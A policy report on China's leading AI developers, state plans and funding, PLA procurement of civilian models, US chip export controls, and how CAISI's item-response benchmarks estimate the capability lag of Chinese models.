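# AI Development Under State Direction in China and US Policy on Chips and Transparency

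## The companies, the technology and the policy question

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, and since early 2025 they have stayed within months of the American companies that lead the field. They have done so with far less computing power, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and with some help from the Chinese state. Seven developers matter most. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (long known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are young AI companies, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet groups that build AI alongside their older businesses. Their main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. All of them compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

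### How developers build, run and copy a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with input text to produce an output. To train the model, the developer first runs enormous quantities of text through it, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for solving tasks. When the model is run, the weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

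Training and running a model both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Training takes a great deal of compute before the model has any customers, and running it takes more with every user. Developers have found ways to use less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) it uses 104 billion of them, under 4%, for each token, because it routes each token through 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks.

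Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their combined computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak rate at which a single Nvidia H100 performs 8-bit operations, about 2,000 trillion a second, so a chip with half that rate counts as half a unit. The measure leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same peak rate and also counts as one unit, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for running big models.

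An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but the training data usually stays private. After release, the developer cannot recall the weights or reliably see who uses them. Large models need a lot of hardware to run. At roughly four bits per weight, K3 fills about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linking 64 or more AI chips to serve it, so most users still pay a company to host the model.

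Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. AI companies everywhere do this to some extent, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) notes, and the dispute is over scale and permission. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of using huge numbers of queries to harvest their models' reasoning, an accusation Beijing calls baseless. An American startup, Thinking Machines, has also used a Chinese model's outputs, generating early post-training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

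### The developers

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company took no outside money until mid-2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion on terms that The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) called unusual. Investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with a five-year bar on selling. The exception was China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its votes. It contributed about $150 million, or 2% of the round, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). After a later fundraising, which implied a value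 of $86 billion, Liang still held 67.4% of the company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and sells access to the models at very low prices. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, offers its Kimi models as a chatbot, a coding tool and a service that other companies build into their software. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Google and Meta, founded it in early 2023. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Its valuation rose from just over $20 billion in May 2026 to about $50 billion in October. That month, The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $1 billion, up from $300 million in June.

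Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu, which now uses the English name Z.ai, in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese developer of generative AI to sell shares to the public, raising $558 million in Hong Kong. Its early backers included Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds. According to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*, their support helped it win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer customised systems to public cloud services. The state is therefore both a shareholder and a customer. Z.ai's GLM models are aimed at coding and cybersecurity. In the first half of 2026 its revenue quintupled from a year earlier to 953.9 million yuan (about $140 million), and it lost 2 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

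MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu and raised $619 million. It sells language models to developers and businesses and also runs consumer products, the best known of which is the video generator Hailuo AI. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, 60.8% of it from outside mainland China, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The company spent $296.9 million on research and development in the same six months, about two and a half times its revenue, and attributed the increase over the previous year mainly to cloud services for training (MiniMax, 2026).

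The three internet groups can pay for models out of other income. Alibaba, whose main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing, makes the Qwen models, which Chinese companies and government services use widely. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and is a large games publisher, develops the Hy models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals. Tencent's investments may matter as much as its models. It has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and Alibaba has invested in the last two, so these companies have financial ties even though their products compete.

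ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, is by far the richest of the privately held developers. Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. ByteDance makes the Doubao chatbot, which has about 380 million monthly users, and the Seedance video generator. Its Seed team, which builds the underlying models, reports directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, and the founder, Zhang Yiming.

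Heavy spending has not put ByteDance ahead of the top American labs. Zhang told his AI staff in November 2026 that he expected technical parity with those labs no earlier than 2029 or 2030, even with up to $70 billion of investment over three years, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* (2026). In early December, Zhu Wenjia, a leader of the Seed team, also described the gap as fairly large. According to a summary of Zhu's remarks in *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Seed chooses not to distil because copying brings quick results but hides the feedback a team needs to learn from its own experiments. Neither is a neutral source, since Zhang had a spending programme to justify and Zhu had a research strategy to defend. Still, their estimates fit poorly with the impression of near-equality that Moonshot's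 launches have given.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. At the end of 2024, the world's most advanced AI companies had all been American, and few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only about $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Investors asked whether good AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, then the largest such loss in US stock market history. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that favours making AI safe before making it more powerful, many people,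 including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, concluded that US export controls on chips had failed.

Moonshot revived the argument when it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It published the weights ten days later, making K3 the largest open-weight model up to then. The company placed K3 behind the strongest American models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 points to 35 on one test of long programming jobs, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, it scored 43.5% without tools against Fable 5's 53.3%. Outside testers broadly agreed that K3 was close to the leading American models. Laurie Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, wrote that Vals AI ranked K3 second overall behind Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis found it comparable to slightly older models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

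Moonshot also charged less for K3 than Anthropic did for Fable, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50. K3 was still expensive for a Chinese model. Fortune listed prices of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Within a week, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

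Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and its weights on November 4. It kept the model at about the same size and put much more compute into post-training. In the company's own tests, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets coding agents practical tasks on a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that it also cost a third less than K3. This time, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data to make the model less useful to attackers. The reduction was modest by the company's own measurement, with the released version solving 81% of the problems on its hacking test and a version without the restriction solving 90.5%.

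### The policy question

The United States therefore has a rival that is close behind, partly steered by its government and hard to observe. China is close enough that Washington has to take it into account when setting rules for American AI companies, but officials must do so without a clear view of what Chinese companies are actually doing.

The Chinese state partly steers the country's AI companies. Private founders run most of them, and Liang has more control over DeepSeek than most American founders have over their companies. But a state fund has a vote at DeepSeek, and local governments have invested in Z.ai. When the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot learn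 from the weights what data the developer trained it on, how much compute the training took, or whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model.

Selling chips to Chinese developers and refusing to sell them both have drawbacks. Chips that reach Chinese developers help them train better models and serve more users. Refusing to sell costs American companies revenue and gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to domestic hardware. Z.ai has begun to switch, and says it tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Huang wants to sell so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. 80,000 Hours observes that this position is also very good for Nvidia.

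American businesses already rely on Chinese open-weight models. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, and the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. A ban would deprive companies like these of cheap models without removing the copies already downloaded elsewhere. If the US government doesn't restrict the models, more American software will depend on systems whose training no American regulator has been able to examine.

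Disclosure by American developers raises a similar difficulty. Regulators and the public need to know what frontier models can do and how their makers test them, but competitors can also read anything a company publishes, and they may not have to publish the same information themselves. Speed is the underlying concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts. A government that reasons this way will hesitate over any rule that might delay its own companies, including one that requires longer testing of a dangerous model before release.

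## What the Chinese state directs

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) observes that Washington largely attributes China's rapid AI development to deliberate industrial policy, but argues that market forces matter just as much. The phrase "state-directed" covers several tools, which different officials control and which affect companies in very different ways. For example, a five-year plan gives a company nothing until someone funds it, whereas the state planning agency undid a $2 billion takeover with a single sentence.

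### National plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, reports that the government also wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that creates more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. The Ministry of Science and Technology took charge at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years up to early 2020 a "go-go era" in which central and local governments invested heavily and regulated little.

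The AI Plus programme of August 2025 mostly promotes the use of AI. The State Council (2025) instructed provinces and ministries to spread the technology through six fields, including industry, science and public administration. The target is for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies added a manufacturing programme, with targets of three to five general-purpose industrial models and 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. Two months later the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the plan refers to AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan, and pledges "extraordinary measures" to make China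 a leader in AI and other advanced technologies.

These plans affect companies indirectly, through local governments. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the sectors the central government has chosen, so a national target leads to local spending. Local officials also decide the plans' details.

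Specialists disagree about what the central government ultimately wants. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology for the economy and are not trying to build AGI, meaning AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything. American Affairs instead describes a government that has yet to choose a single approach, and cites signs that party officials now take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. The published targets measure how widely people use AI, which fits Chan's view. But a country could meet them with models well behind the frontier, so they are a poor test of whether the plans have helped the leading labs.

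### State investment

Much of the state's investment in AI passes through government guidance funds, which officials set up to steer capital towards favoured industries. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts the capital committed to these funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) across all industries, including money not yet paid in. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

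The industry and finance ministries created a National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025, with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), days after Washington tightened its controls on semiconductors. Within a year, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and the finance ministry launched a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund for AI and other technologies. Chan gives the venture fund's size as $138 billion, which is close to the total that officials hope it will draw from regional and private investors over its lifetime. The AI fund is small compared with the industry's own spending. Its capital is less than a sixth of the $53 billion that Alibaba alone plans to invest in AI over three years.

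National fund managers rarely pick the companies. They pass money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds usually run by private venture capitalists, and each layer adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results within that time. Many also require companies to put money back into the local economy. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back an investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a deadline for going public. Wang concludes that a fund with a nominal horizon of 15 to 20 years often demands returns in three to five.

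State money has become more important partly because other investors have pulled back. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds. Yet DeepSeek built V3, R1 and V4 without any outside funding.

The spending has produced a crowded market. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition a significant waste of computing power. Wang argues that the waste is useful because overcrowding pushes prices down and the surviving companies learn to sell abroad. The precedent is electric cars, where about 400 of 500 Chinese ventures closed and BYD went on to outsell Tesla. The comparison is weaker for language models because ByteDance could afford to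 cut prices without a guidance fund. According to Lin, the price war began in May 2024, when ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%.

### Shared compute and city subsidies

The NDRC more directly influences where data centers are built. In 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters that sends computing work, such as training AI models, from the coast to provinces such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. The government promises in its new five-year plan to keep building a national network that pools compute and distributes work across it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees this as a response to US export controls, which force China to get more out of the hardware it already has.

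Wang reports that many data centers have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since the 2023 boom. Planners proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside western China, and have since scrapped more than 100. Meanwhile, ByteDance and Baidu complain that they are short of compute. RAND lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies among the wasteful parts of Chinese policy.

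Cities subsidise compute with vouchers, which the NDRC began to encourage in December 2023. A voucher typically covers 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing time to train a model. American Affairs puts the standard value at $140,000 to $200,000, rising to as much as $1.1 million in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips and 30% on foreign ones, a mild incentive to use domestic chips.

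Dozens of cities also pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000) for each model they register, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou gives 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source, and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing. Payments like these could once cover an important training run, since MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. They are now small compared with spending at the leading labs. MiniMax's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 was about 270 times the largest Hangzhou voucher.

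### Control over foreign deals

Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, became famous in 2025 and for a while was known as "the second DeepSeek". The company then moved to Singapore, cut its staff in China to a technical core and stopped serving Chinese customers. On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to Reuters.

China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, after Meta had completed its purchase of Manus. In March the authorities barred the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw. The order was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China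 blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It also gave no reasons. The law firm O’Melveny notes that officials referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, perhaps to focus on the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the order is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

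Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law, but separated from Manus anyway. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that in June early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion. On September 1 Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the state newspaper Global Times. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that Beijing's likely reasons included the origin of the early research and the fear of losing engineers and their know-how.

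The NDRC has also intervened before any sale took place. In April Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told the startups Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. The regulators also reportedly told ByteDance not to let its shareholders sell to American investors without clearance. Washington also restricts some of the same investments. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which could restrict the release of weights but would not affect foreign use through websites and apps, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

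### Approval before launch

Since 2023, companies have had to file a generative AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC decides whether to approve it. A company applies to the local CAC office, which passes the filing to the central one. The company must show how its product avoids 31 categories of risk. These range from discrimination and psychological harm to violating "core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Qian says the wait is usually two to five months for a new model and two to three for a service that runs an existing one.

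The filing requirement gives the state a veto, but it does little to constrain frontier research. A company can train a model, use it internally or sell it overseas without filing. Developers also rarely refile when they update a model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry.

The CAC may be using its veto sparingly, though the evidence is thin. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, from May 2026, describes a visit to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other companies. In one late-night conversation, the visitor heard that the regulator was holding back for now to let the industry develop. The visitor also had the impression that the labs side with the growth-minded NDRC but depend on the CAC for permits, and that they are rushing to do as much as they can before someone stops them.

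### A central campaign or a crowded market

Outsiders can also use the registry to check who builds Chinese AI. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, dating up to November 2025. Some list generative AI services with their makers and locations, and distinguish companies that train or adapt a model from those that only deploy one. Others list individual functions, such as generating video, and Qian used these to see what the leading developers were working on.

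Private companies dominated both development and deployment throughout the period. State-owned enterprises were the most active part of the state, but each had filed few models. China Mobile had filed three, China Telecom five and the computing group Inspur seven. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants. Most leading developers were building products for particular markets, with Alibaba concentrating on shopping and Tencent on entertainment. DeepSeek and Moonshot were unusual in focusing on large general-purpose text models. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for over 80% of development and deployment. Qian links this partly to the richer local governments there, which can outbid the rest, and concludes that competition between cities shapes the industry as much as the central government's ambitions do.

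Some limits of this evidence come from the registry, which excludes military research and systems that companies use only internally, where a state programme might well be. A count of filings also gives a trivial chatbot the same weight as a frontier model. In an earlier count of registrations, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 66 from Alibaba and only three from DeepSeek. Qian also warns that some cities inflate the numbers by paying for each filing. Perhaps most important, a filing identifies who built a model but not who paid for it. Qian groups Z.ai with the startups, for example, although local governments have invested in it. The study is strong evidence that state bodies do not build most of China's AI, but much weaker evidence about how far the state influences the companies that do.

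RAND reached a similar judgment by studying the policies. It attributes most of the growth to innovation at private technology firms, and thinks state support for research, talent and compute has made those firms more competitive despite the waste. In its view, market competition and public investment together will probably keep China at least a close second to the United States.

People who see a campaign led from the center can cite the state's role in everything around the labs. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) describes a state that plans power stations, transmission lines and data centers together, trains researchers, and guarantees Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand. Yu borrows an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." *American Affairs* finds no American equivalent of the national computing network or the vouchers. Lin accepts that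 Beijing has the legal means to make companies do what it wants.

The companies' behaviour is harder to reconcile with state direction. They poach one another's researchers, and provinces finance rival firms to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition and the Politburo has started a campaign against it, so far without meaningful results, according to Wang. A government that closely controlled these companies would not need a campaign to change their prices. Central officials have great power over electricity, foreign ownership and political content, but the evidence favours the view that the market, rather than the state, determines what companies train and what they charge for it.

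How much the state matters also depends on the company. Lin cites Z.ai as an example of local governments funding rival champions. By March 2025, Z.ai had raised $257 million in a burst of state-backed funding, and it also sells to state-owned enterprises. MiniMax, by contrast, earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

More state money does not always mean more political control. In tests that Lingua Sinica describes, models from Z.ai and Moonshot discussed China's human rights record more readily than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's answers became more guarded after China's leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its models. These are one tester's impressions, but they suggest that fame and government customers may bring a company more political pressure than state shareholders do.

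### Military use of civilian models and chips

The US government justifies its chip controls by saying that advanced computing helps the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA certainly wants AI. According to the defence publisher Janes, the 15th Five-Year Plan makes the PLA's move to "intelligentised" warfare a priority. It is harder to establish what the PLA has obtained from civilian companies, and most of the public evidence comes from procurement notices.

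In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of PLA notices from the past three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another notice called for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third called for a model to use in "psychological attack" and propaganda. A unit in Anhui wanted a training range for cyber operations that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration".

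Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools within six months of 2025. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built. A tender is evidence of what a unit wants, which may differ from what it gets. DeepSeek may also not have taken part in the projects whose tenders name it, because a defence contractor can download the published weights and adapt them on its own.

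Contract awards are firmer evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, identified 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence research institutes. But among organisations with at least two awards, newer vendors outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Civilian technology was therefore reaching the military through many small suppliers before DeepSeek released R1, though the data end too early to show what happened afterwards.

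The PLA also asks for American chips by name. In May 2025 one of its laboratories sought sixteen H100s, which are under US export controls, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Qwen models. In a July 2024 notice, the PLA requested supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA does not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them. However, many of the notices require domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses.

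Universities may be another channel. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The military connections in its examples are indirect. For instance, one university wanted chips to remotely control a container terminal, and its defence link is that it has supplied a ship design institute under a state-owned defence manufacturer.

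These quantities are very small. Sixteen H100s is a quarter of the minimum that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3, and limits on bulk sales are unlikely to keep so few chips out of a determined laboratory. The stronger military case for the controls concerns the civilian labs, through which the PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the chips help companies such as DeepSeek train better models, which the PLA then adopts, so slowing the companies would also slow the military.

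## How far Chinese models lag

To judge whether chip controls slow Chinese companies down, officials need to know how far behind those companies are. Analysts usually measure this as a capability lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. Recent estimates run from zero to ten months. They differ partly because the lag changed during 2026, but more because testers chose different tests. Different testers placed the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, anywhere from two to eight months behind.

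### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. No single benchmark reliably measures the lag, because models have different strengths and tests go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judged Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 by four benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time, but today's leading models would get nearly everything right on them. Analysts therefore combine results from many benchmarks into a single ability score for each model.

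The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, does this with a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and assumes that

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i solves task j, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

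CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from a table of which models solved which tasks, finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Because the fit includes task difficulty, analysts can compare two models that did not take exactly the same tests.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds. The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between their abilities and is the same for every task. CAISI puts abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every 200 points roughly triples the odds.

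The last step is to find when an American model first matched the Chinese model's score. Scores rarely match exactly, because progress comes in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on a similar scale, the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Some analysts instead fit a trend line through each country's leading models and measure the time between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change of pace.

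### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, using rented cloud servers and DeepSeek's recommended settings. Two benchmarks were not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. Only a few outside organisations may have seen that part.

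| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
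| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All domains | Fitted ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. But in DeepSeek's own report, on tests the company had chosen, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

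Most of V4 Pro's deficit comes from ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test. The mathematics tests hardly separate the models, because even GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, scores at least 90% on each. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.4 mini ties with V4 Pro and beats Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, has a fitted ability of 1260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro's 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so 460 points multiply the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. A large difference in ability can be invisible on an easy test, because GPT-5.5 has almost no room to do better on tasks that V4 Pro almost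 always solves.

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that had similar ability and did not charge much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. It used V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, from before DeepSeek made its price cut permanent, so V4 Pro is now cheaper relative to GPT-5.4 mini than these figures show.

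### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so there is some reason to suspect that CAISI picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that a faulty installation held the model back. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from outside government, also supports CAISI's result. It found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. CAISI's result is what one would expect from a set that includes private tests.

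Committing in advance rules out cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the mix of tests was good. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects to indexes with hand-set weights. The criticism was aimed at a commercial index, but it also applies to CAISI, which weights its five domains equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it may have counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

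The mix of benchmarks matters when comparing CAISI's results. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, down from eight in May. But the July benchmarks did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that had lowered V4 Pro's results most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro. Some of the apparent progress between May and July may therefore come from the change of tests.

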